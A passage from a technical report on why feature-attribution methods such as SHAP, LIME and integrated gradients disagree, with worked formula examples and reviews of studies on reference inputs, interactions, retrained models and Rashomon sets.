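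Two studies from 2026 found conflicts between outputs that are not attributions as this report uses the term. In one of them, *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), language models decided whether records matched and then explained their decisions in two formats, one stating which features mattered and the other stating what change would reverse the decision. The two explanations overlapped little for ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1, and more for Claude 4.6. These conflicts could arise because a model describes its own reasons inaccurately, whereas SHAP and LIME don't rely on a model's self-description.

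*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve methods that score training examples instead of input features. Methods of the same type, such as those based on gradients or on word overlap, agreed closely, while methods of different types were poor substitutes for each other. Neely's feature attributions on DistilBERT showed much the same pattern, since the pairs that still agreed were those with a common design.

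## Why methods disagree, even about a model that is certain and correct

If methods agree mainly when they share a design, much of their disagreement may come from the methods instead of the model. Disagreement can serve as a warning about the model only if irregular models make methods diverge and other causes of divergence are rare or easy to hold constant. Small formulas can test both conditions because we know exactly what the model computes.

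### Three models worked by hand

Each model below has two features, and each calculation uses an all-zeros reference input. SHAP here means the version in which an absent feature takes its value from the reference input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines this version among several.

| Model | Input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
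| $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5x_2$ | (3, 1) | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2^2$ | (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | (10, 10) | 2, 1 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |

**Saturation.** The first model could be a risk score in which one missed payment adds a point and further ones add nothing. The applicant has missed three payments, so $x_1 = 3$, where the score is flat and the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and multiplies it by the change in $x_1$, which is 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the line, until $x_1$ reaches 1, and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3 and the attribution is 1. Missed payments therefore rank first under integrated gradients and last under the gradient.

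Both attributions are correct. A fourth missed payment would not change the score, while clearing all three would lower it by a point. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth example of the same effect. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is only 0.034, although the output is 0.993 higher than at $x = 0$.

Saturation can even make disagreement grow with the model's confidence. Many classifiers convert a raw score into a probability with a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. In a logistic regression that gives a probability of 50% at the reference input, the gradient × input scores and the integrated gradients scores both add up to 0.12 for an input with a probability of 62%. At 99.3%, they add up to 0.03 and 0.49 respectively. The flattening shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so both methods still rank the features in the same order. But a check based on differences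 in the size of the scores would flag the most confident predictions.

**Interaction.** In the second model, both features equal $t$ a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The gradient for $x_1$ is $t^2$, which averages 1/3, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $2t^2$, which averages 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_2$ twice as much credit as $x_1$. SHAP only uses inputs in which each feature is either present or absent. Neither feature raises the output alone, but together they raise it by 1, so SHAP splits the credit equally. Both methods' attributions sum to the output, and the model doesn't determine whether the squared feature deserves more credit.

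The same calculation for $x_1^a x_2^b$ gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ shares of $a/(a+b)$ and $b/(a+b)$ under integrated gradients and one half each under SHAP. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that, given a continuity condition, a gradient-based method's attributions for such products of powers determine its attributions for every analytic function, meaning any function that a power series can represent.

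When both exponents are 1, the conflict disappears. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that SHAP and integrated gradients with the same reference input agree on simple products of different features and on differentiable additive models, in which each feature contributes separately. This is why the two methods agreed on the loan formula despite its joint term, so their agreement doesn't rule out a strong interaction.

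Feng and colleagues also single out the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which arises naturally in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. At (3, 2), integrated gradients gives 3 and 0, because $x_1$ is the larger feature all along the line. SHAP gives 2 and 1, because $x_2$ would raise the output if $x_1$ were absent.

**Agreement on a wrong answer.** Suppose a bank fitted the third model to inputs between 0 and 1, where it was accurate, and then applied it at (10, 10), where it predicts 30. If the true relation is $2\min(x_1, 1) + \min(x_2, 1)$, which flattens once both inputs reach 1, the right answer is 3. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP all return 20 and 10, so they agree even though the prediction is ten times too large.

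If the model had learned the true relation, gradient × input would return 0 for both features at this input, and integrated gradients would return 2 and 1. The methods would then disagree about a correct prediction, although they agree about the wrong prediction the model actually makes.

### Linear approximations over different neighborhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight methods all approximate the model with a linear one near the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs count as near, and in whether the linear model must match the original model's output or its gradient. Seven of the eight appear below.

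| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts of the input | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random shifts | Gradient |
| Gradient × input | The whole input, scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input, scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | Output |
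| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Output |

This explains why the methods disagree about the saturated model. Tiny shifts around (3, 1) never take $x_1$ below 1, so $x_1$ has no effect on the output. But $x_1$ is below 1 in a third of the scaled copies and in every copy where it is set to zero.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear explanation of the model can achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits its own neighborhood, its error is at least $d$ in some other neighborhood. For a nonlinear model, $d$ is above zero, so no linear explanation can be accurate everywhere, and two explanations can conflict even though each is accurate in its own neighborhood. For a linear model, $d$ is zero, and one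 explanation can be right in every neighborhood, whether or not the model's predictions are right.

They tested the account on networks trained to predict life expectancy from health and economic data. For a network with three hidden layers, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and the other five methods in the table formed a second group. Krishna and colleagues had found the same split among gradient-based methods on tabular data. To see which group better identified unimportant features, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, the second group did better, but when they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did. This kind of faithfulness test can't settle a disagreement impartially, because it favors methods that alter inputs in a similar way.

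*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) partly accepts the view that disagreement is expected because methods measure different things, and that it gives complementary insights into a model. In the saturated model, a gradient of 0 and an integrated gradients score of 1 together indicate that missed payments mattered and that their effect has reached a ceiling. This is useful information about the shape of the function, but it is no reason to distrust the prediction.

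### A limit on what SHAP and integrated gradients reveal

The linear example showed that methods can agree on a bad prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result about how little certain attributions reveal, including when they agree. It covers methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$, the gap between the model's output and its average output over a reference distribution $\mu$.
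- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For integrated gradients, $\mu$ is usually a single reference input.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds to feature $j$ near an input $x$. Fix a radius $\delta$ and two candidate behaviors, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, each a function of $x_j$ on the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. For example, one could be increasing and the other decreasing. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ contain every model in the class whose output follows $g^{(0)}$ on that interval when the other features stay fixed, and define $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ likewise. The user sees the attribution and applies any decision rule $h$, possibly a random one. Let $\mathrm{Spec}(h)$ be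 the lowest probability, over all models in $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$, that the rule correctly picks $g^{(0)}$. Let $\mathrm{Sens}(h)$ be the lowest probability, over all models in $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$, that it correctly picks $g^{(1)}$. Then for every complete and linear method and every rule $h$,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so in this worst-case sense no rule beats guessing.

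The result assumes that feature $j$ can vary continuously over a range wider than the interval, and that $\mu$ gives positive probability to the part of that range outside the interval. It also assumes that the model class includes, for each candidate behavior, every function that follows it on the interval and is continuous and linear in two pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of modest size satisfy the second assumption when the behaviors are piecewise linear, but linear models don't.

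An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. If the reference value is 0 and the input is 1, a complete method must give the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 between those points, while another's rises from 0 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.5. The feature gets a score of 0.5 in both models, although raising it slightly above 1 would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's.

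Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any local behavior and any score. For each combination, there is a model that behaves that way near $x$ and for which every complete and linear method assigns feature $j$ that score. SHAP and integrated gradients can therefore agree perfectly on a feature and still give no information about its local effect. The plain gradient can show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, so on such a model the user may get the answer from the method that disagrees with the other two.

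The theorem limits what complete and linear attributions reveal about local behavior, whether or not they conflict. It doesn't establish, as Sarpong and Commey say it does, that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable because no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a rich class, so trained models could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used feature scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and to identify features to which the output was especially sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

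*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down the functions that the model could be. Common explanations are uninformative under weak assumptions about the model, but become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to use attributions to detect hidden irregularity, because the attributions would become informative given a guarantee that the model is regular.

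### Moving the reference input

Researchers disagree about the right attribution even for a linear model. The gradient returns the weights $w_i$, while the other three methods in the worked examples return $w_i x_i$. Han and colleagues argue that an explanation should recover the model, so for continuous data they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or versions of the other gradient-based methods without the multiplication by $x_i$. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that an ideal score is proportional to $w_i x_i$ and concludes that plain gradients are unsuitable for dividing up a prediction. The two papers apply the same test but give conflicting advice because the first treats an attribution as a description of the model and the second as a breakdown of one output.

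Koenen and Wright trace most disagreement among attribution methods for neural networks to the reference input. Some methods, such as gradient × input, always use a reference of zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose the reference, and methods based on Shapley values average over many references.

Changing the reference can reverse the ranking of features even in a simple model. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 across the population and $x_2$ averages 2. For the input (1.5, 2), a reference of zero gives scores of 1.5 and 2, so $x_2$ ranks first. A reference at the population average gives 1.5 and 0, so $x_1$ ranks first. The change of reference lowers the score of $x_2$ by 2 for every input, so the two sets of scores for $x_2$ have a correlation of 1 across the population. However, most of the measures in the previous section compare rankings within a single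 input, and these can still conflict.

Koenen and Wright found this pattern on COMPAS, the criminal-risk dataset. For all methods except plain gradients, scores for a given feature were highly correlated across defendants, although the methods ranked features differently for individual defendants. They also ran simulations with twelve features whose true effects they knew. With standardized features, the methods that allow a choice of reference and those based on Shapley values correlated strongly with the true effects. Plain gradients did poorly, but they did very well in another simulation that tested how well methods identified which features mattered at all.

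Their conclusion that disagreement comes mainly from the reference input goes somewhat beyond this evidence. The simulated data contained neither interactions nor correlated features. On an additive model, SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly when they use the same reference input, so the simulations left out a major alternative cause of disagreement. The COMPAS result is stronger evidence, since real data can contain interactions, but it comes from only one dataset.

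### Interactions and regional explanations

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) holds the reference data fixed and studies the remaining disagreement among SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance. Partial dependence changes one feature at a time in the reference data and records the effect on the output. Permutation importance replaces one feature of the real input with reference values. For the loan applicant from the first section, with a clean record as the reference input, the three methods give the following scores.

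| Mark against the applicant | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Adding a short history to a clean record doesn't change the score, but removing it from the applicant's record lowers the score by 4. SHAP splits the joint effect evenly among the marks that interact. All three methods agree on the other marks.

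Laberge and colleagues prove that the three methods agree on any additive model when they use the same reference data, so any disagreement among them under that condition shows that the model has interactions. This is the clearest support for the idea that disagreement reflects the model's shape, but the result doesn't extend to every pair of methods. The gradient and integrated gradients conflict on the saturated model, even though it is additive.

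They reduce the disagreement by splitting the input space. Consider a model that outputs $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least 0 and $x_2$ otherwise. The three methods disagree strongly about the importance of $x_1$ when the reference data cover all inputs. On either side of the boundary at $x_1 = 0$, the model is linear and the methods agree. They find such boundaries by growing a decision tree, choosing each split to make the model as close to additive as possible within each region.

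The researchers tested this on 60 random forests and boosted-tree models trained on six datasets. Explanations tend to become smaller within any small region, which alone reduces the distance between them, so they compared their trees against both random splits and an ordinary regression tree. The regression tree shrank the explanations most, but the researchers' trees reduced disagreement more.

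In one of these models, a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the methods disagreed about how much it mattered whether the day was a working day. Permutation importance ranked this feature second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The trees split on it first, which showed that the effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The disagreement correctly located an interaction between the two features. This interaction was no sign of a fault, since people commute on working days.

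The regional method also shows that the amount of disagreement depends on the analyst's choices. Splitting the reference data reduces disagreement without changing the model's predictions. An alarm based on the raw amount of disagreement would therefore give different readings for the same model depending on the reference data. Laberge and colleagues treat agreement as desirable throughout, though they acknowledge other work that uses disagreement to detect irregularities in a model or its data.

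### Sampling error and correlated features

Some disagreement comes from approximation. Suppose a bank estimates the loan applicant's SHAP scores from a random sample of feature orderings. Inquiries should rank second, but with 16 orderings, credit history or utilization will overtake them in about 21% of runs. With 100, this falls to about 1%.

Missed payments add 3 in every order, so their score has no sampling error. The error here comes entirely from the joint term, so an undersampled estimate is noisiest for the features that interact. Someone who looked only at which applicants produced conflicting lists could mistake this noise for a deeper property of the model. Running the same method again with more samples would show that it is sampling error.

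Correlated features cause disagreement that more samples can't remove. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, with both averaging 0. At (1, 1), SHAP under the interventional rule, which fills in absent features independently of the known ones, gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 and $x_2$ a credit of 0. The conditional rule fills in absent features based on the known ones, so it gives each feature 0.5, because knowing $x_2$ reveals the output even though the formula uses only $x_1$. Sarpong and Commey report a theorem that the two rules can differ by an arbitrary factor for perfectly correlated features. An auditor using the conditional rule could therefore see a forbidden feature receive substantial credit even though the model never uses it.

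*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when several models fit the data equally well, no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking is one that orders every pair of features. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking has to change between the models, so it can't be stable. This conflict arises even with a single attribution method.

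### What remains when the settings match

Besides their strict condition that two methods share all their settings, including the path, Sarpong and Commey propose a practical check with four steps:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output, such as the same class score, and use the same features, such as words or whole sentences.
2. Compare their value functions and reference inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
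4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

The check works well on the saturated model. The comparison fails at the second step because only integrated gradients uses a reference input. Replacing the gradient with SHAP, with the same reference input, removes the conflict.

On the interaction model, SHAP and integrated gradients explain the same output, use the same features and reference input, and have no approximation error, so their disagreement passes the check. It doesn't meet the stricter condition, because integrated gradients follows a straight line to the input while SHAP changes one feature at a time. The disagreement still reflects the squared term in the model's interaction, even though the model is certain and correct. On the linear model applied far outside its training data, the methods agree, so there is no disagreement to check.

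When settings are matched, the remaining disagreement mostly measures interactions between features. It could still reveal a fault if a model had learned interactions that don't exist. Feng and colleagues ran relevant simulations. They generated 10,000 cases from an additive formula with five features, added noise, and trained neural networks on them. They then compared SHAP with integrated gradients on 100 inputs, using the same reference input for both methods. The two methods agree exactly on the true formula, so apart from numerical error, any difference between them on a fitted network must come from interactions that the network learned by mistake. The simulations showed only small differences.

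In a second simulation, the true formula contained several interactions, including a product with a squared term and a maximum. SHAP and integrated gradients now disagreed more on the fitted networks, but they disagreed by similar amounts on the true formula, so most of the disagreement would have remained even if the networks had been perfect. The study didn't examine whether the methods differed more on inputs that the networks predicted badly. Feng's team could separate real interactions from mistaken ones only because they had written the formula themselves. A bank has no such formula for loan defaults, and real or mistaken interactions could produce the same amount of disagreement.

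## Disagreement across methods, runs, nearby inputs and models

A bank that doesn't know the true formula can still look for interactions its model learned by mistake by retraining the model on different samples of borrowers. Those interactions should vary more between the retrained models than real ones do. This check compares models, whereas comparing attribution methods uses a single model. Researchers use words such as "disagreement", "instability" and "uncertainty" for both comparisons and for two others.

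| What varies | What stays fixed | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution method | Model and input | The methods answer different questions about the model, or use different settings |
| The random samples one method draws | Model, input and method | The method used too few samples |
| The input, slightly | Model and method | The attribution changes quickly around this input |
| The trained model, among equally accurate ones | Input and method | The training data leave open how much each feature should count |

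Variation across models is the closest of these to epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. The other comparisons involve only one model, so a shortage of training data can affect them only indirectly, by making that model's function irregular.

### A linear model trained on ten borrowers

For example, suppose a bank fits the risk score $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to ten borrowers by least squares. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise in the outcomes has variance 1. The true weights are 2 and 1, and the fit happens to recover them.

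For an applicant at (1, 1), with an all-zeros reference input, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input all return 2 and 1. LIME without a penalty fits a linear model exactly, so repeated runs also return 2 and 1. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises its attribution score by 0.2. These results would be the same if the bank had trained this model on a million borrowers instead of ten, so none of the comparisons reveals how small the training set was.

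Comparing models does reveal it. If the bank refitted the model to ten new borrowers with the same features but fresh noise, the weights would vary with covariance

$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 9\\ 9 & 10\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.53 & -0.47\\ -0.47 & 0.53\end{pmatrix}$$

Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.73, and the second feature would overtake the first in 24% of refits. With a thousand similar borrowers, the standard deviation would be 0.07 and the order would almost never change. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink like this as data is added, but the bank has to vary the data to see it. Least squares has a single solution here, so refitting to the same ten borrowers with a new random seed would change nothing.

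Even variation across models is not the same as uncertainty about the prediction. If each model's scores add up to its output, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, \phi_j)$$

where the variance and covariances are taken across models. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) uses these covariances to trace an ensemble's uncertainty to single features and pairs of features. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) keeps only the variances of the individual scores.

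Those variances can be a misleading guide to the prediction's uncertainty. At (1, 1), both scores have a variance of 0.53, but their errors largely cancel, so the prediction's variance is only 0.11. The models give different scores there but nearly the same prediction. At (1, −1), the scores have the same variances, but their errors reinforce each other, so the prediction's variance is 2. This is 19 times as high as at (1, 1), because the ten borrowers include few people with such a combination.

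### Repeated runs and how to measure them

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that put an interval around each feature's score. They add an error term to the linear model that each method fits, and estimate it along with the scores. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, 100 altered copies of the record gave overlapping intervals, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, being female clearly mattered most.

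They tested 95% intervals computed from 100 copies by checking how often these contained the scores computed from 10,000 copies. Across tabular and image data, the intervals contained those scores 91 to 97% of the time for Bayesian LIME and 88 to 98% for Bayesian SHAP. They also prove that the uncertainty about the scores shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. A bank can therefore shrink this uncertainty toward zero by querying the model more often, even if the model was trained on only ten borrowers.

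The error term doesn't vanish. It converges to the mismatch between the linear explanation and the model around the input. This mismatch also affects run-to-run noise, because the number of copies needed for an interval of width $W$ is proportional to

$$\frac{s^2}{W^2}$$

where $s^2$ measures the mismatch. Halving the width takes four times as many copies, and inputs around which the model is less linear need more. On images of the digit 4, the number needed for even the loosest interval ranged from 200 to 5,000. At a fixed budget, then, noisy runs can point to a complicated function, though not to whether the complications are real or mistaken.

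Sampling noise also affects comparisons of nearby inputs, since explaining each altered input takes a new run. Slack and colleagues measured how much attributions changed relative to small changes in the input. Their Bayesian versions of the explanation methods, which choose samples to reduce uncertainty, were 53% more stable on average than the ordinary versions. The models were the same, so part of the original instability must have come from the explanation methods.

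*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) compares seven measures of variation across runs. Three of its results on a diabetes dataset are below, where higher values mean more variation. Kendall's coefficient measures how consistently the runs order the features, and CXPlain trains a second model to produce the attribution scores.

| Method | Standard deviation | 1 − Kendall's coefficient | 1 − rank agreement |
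|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.011 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Bayesian LIME | 0.031 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CXPlain | 0.048 | 0.55 | 0 |

CXPlain's scores varied most in size, but its rank agreement was perfect. Another measure, feature agreement, showed no variation even for random scores, because it compared the top eight features on a dataset that has only eight. The measures therefore aren't interchangeable. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the size of a feature's score and its variation across runs (0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on synthetic data), so a high score isn't necessarily stable.

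Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared variation across SHAP runs with variation across models. They either kept the model and drew a new sample of 100 reference inputs for SHAP, or retrained the model with a new seed. In one example from German Credit, the model confidently rejected an applicant, but two SHAP runs had no top-three feature in common.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two smaller datasets (392 and 988 cases), while resampling the reference inputs caused more on the two larger ones (about 45,000 cases each). One would expect this if a lack of data mainly affects variation across models, but the four datasets differ in many ways besides size. Replacing the sampled reference inputs with cluster averages made attributions more repeatable across runs but not necessarily more accurate, since it could move the scores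 far from those computed with the full training data.

### Retrained networks and selective ensembles

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can assign the same labels everywhere and still have unrelated gradients. The proof builds the second classifier by shifting almost any bounded, continuous function above zero where the first classifier's label is positive and below zero where it is negative. The shifts make the two classifiers' labels match without changing the function's gradients, except close to the boundary between classes. The result holds only when labels alone are compared, because two models that gave identical probabilities everywhere would also have identical gradients.

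They then trained 500 neural networks per tabular dataset from different random starts, and another 500 with a different training example left out each time. The table shows the average share of top-five features that two gradient attributions had in common. For comparison, the last column gives the overlap between attributions for different inputs to one network from the first group.

| Dataset | Same input, new random start | Same input, one example left out | Different inputs, same network |
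|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Adult income | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

On German Credit, which had only 800 training examples, two networks' attributions for the same applicant were barely more alike than one network's attributions for two different applicants. Predictions varied too, and for 57% of test applicants, at least two of 24 networks with different random starts disagreed. The seizure networks' attributions were even less consistent, but these networks were 97.5% accurate and, by the same measure, disagreed on only 6% of inputs. Attributions can therefore vary widely across models even when predictions are reliable.

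A *selective ensemble* takes a vote among the predictions of retrained models and abstains unless a statistical test shows that the leading label's majority is unlikely to be chance. At the 5% level used in the main experiments, at least nine of ten models must agree, or fifteen of twenty, when there are two classes. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote fails the test. Ensembles of ten or more never disagreed with each other on the test inputs where they gave an answer. Ensembles of twenty models trained from different random starts abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on 1 to 4% of inputs in the other six datasets.

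Judging by accuracy, these abstentions were well placed. On German Credit, the twenty-model majority was right about 80% of the time when the ensemble answered. The difference between the ensemble's accuracy with and without abstention implies that the majority was right only about half the time when it abstained. Some of those applicants may be hard to predict even with more data. Black and colleagues stress that the ensemble aims for the label most retrained models would give, which may be wrong.

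### Sets of equally good models

Retraining a model produces only some of the models that fit the data well. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) instead considers the *Rashomon set*, which is every model of a given type whose loss is below a chosen limit. It ranks one feature above another only if the first matters more in every model in the set. Other pairs stay unranked, so the result is a partial order.

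They applied this to 1,446 house prices with an additive model, for which SHAP and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs, give identical scores. Allowing an extra \$200 of error was enough to make predictions for the cheapest house range from \$40,000 to \$83,000. In the best-fitting model, lacking a garage lowered the predicted price, but the sign of that score varied among the models within this error allowance. As in the ten-borrower example, the two methods agree exactly while equally good models conflict.

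Consensus across models also has limits. For a house that sold for \$466,000, every model in the set ranked overall quality first, yet their predictions ranged from \$350,000 to \$415,000, all at least \$51,000 too low.

The consensus among models also depends on the maximum loss allowed. In a study of COMPAS scores, Laberge and colleagues compared a young Black defendant with an older white defendant who had a lower score. Race increased the difference between their scores in the best-fitting model, but reduced it in some models with a loss at most 2% higher. Age was the most important feature in all of these models. They were substitutes fitted to the scores, so the result doesn't settle how COMPAS itself uses race.

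A fixed limit on extra error also weakens the link with epistemic uncertainty. In the ten-borrower example, changing the weights from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 makes the features equally important and raises the mean squared error by only 0.05. The increase would be the same with a thousand borrowers whose features had the same variances and correlation. A set that allows an extra error of 0.05 therefore never shrinks, however much data the bank collects. The set can measure a lack of data only if the limit falls as the data grow.

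Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, build this into one of their methods. They want an interval that contains the attribution of the true model, or of the best available one, 95% of the time. They tested it on simulated data with 100 examples and three features, two of which were correlated at 0.99.

| Interval | How it is built | Contains the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
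| Naive | Scores of refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | All models within an allowance that falls with more data | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | Models sampled in light of the data and prior assumptions | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | Errors on data simulated from prior assumptions | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive interval was far too narrow. In a related example, refitted models consistently underestimated the importance of one of the correlated features, and the spread among models doesn't reveal a bias they all share. The frequentist interval is very wide, and the Bayesian one contained the true score only 75% of the time when the prior had the wrong mean.

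Marx and colleagues also trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Their intervals for each pixel's SHAP score narrowed rapidly as the number of images grew, and were negligible by 10,000. This is direct evidence that SHAP scores can vary more across plausible models when data is scarce, although the intervals depend on assumed distributions for the network's weights.

### Different types of model

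More data may not reduce disagreement between the attributions of different types of models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with three random seeds. The study compared SHAP rankings only on test inputs where all five models predicted the same class, which gave 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

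Thackshanaramana argues that this gap persists with unlimited data if the true relation contains interactions, because trees can represent them and a linear model can't. If so, the gap comes from restricting one model to a simpler form, not from epistemic uncertainty about the data. The logistic regressions were also less accurate, at 79% against about 82%. A bank that wants to detect a lack of data should therefore compare models of the same type.

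The size of the gap is less certain. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the method was not entirely fixed. With LIME on five datasets, the gap was 0.08 instead of 0.26. In a separate experiment, XGBoost models (boosted trees) trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, which the study takes as proof that training randomness plays no role. But XGBoost's default settings use all the rows and columns, so changing the seed probably reproduced the same model. Neural networks of the same type did vary, with a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

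*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) isolates the effect of training more cleanly by retraining one type of model repeatedly while keeping the attribution method, reference data and preprocessing the same.

### Stability depends on the method too

Even with that design, the measured variation depends on which method the researcher holds fixed. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that any claim about stability should name the attribution method used. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's attributions before and after fine-tuning. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ produce heatmaps from a network's internal activations and gradients. The scores below are the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once, so higher means more stable.

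| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable attributions through fine-tuning under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 ranks first under Grad-CAM++. The comparison covers only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, so changes from wrong to right answers can't explain why the top network differs. ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, which suggests that stability also depends on the network. Fine-tuning also improved the networks, so even faithful attributions may have changed.

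The result supports Elangovan and Ting's claim and gives a bank a reason to measure epistemic uncertainty from predictions. The spread of predictions across retrained models doesn't depend on an attribution method. Once the bank has trained those models, it can also compare their attributions to check whether they reach the same prediction for the same reasons.

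## Whether explanations become unstable where a model is uncertain

The spread of predictions across retrained models shows where a model lacks data. The first premise of the argument from disagreement is that the model's function tends to be irregular in those places. Irregularity is hard to observe directly in a model with many features, so researchers usually alter an input slightly, explain it again with the same method, and check whether the attributions change more for inputs on which the model is uncertain.

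### A test on five datasets

Mikriukov and colleagues ran this test on four tabular datasets and one set of photographs.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Classes | Training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Whether a wine is of high or low quality | 11 | 2 | 4,547 |
| Bean | The variety of a dry bean | 16 | 7 | 9,527 |
| Rice | The variety of a grain of rice | 7 | 2 | 2,667 |
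| Ecoli | Where in the cell a protein sits | 7 | 8 | 235 |
| PlantVillage | Whether a tomato leaf is healthy or has one of two diseases | 128 × 128 color pixels | 3 | 3,936 |

They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of boosted trees on the tabular data. They explained all of these models with SHAP and LIME, and also applied gradient-based methods to the neural network. They used a separate image network for the photographs.

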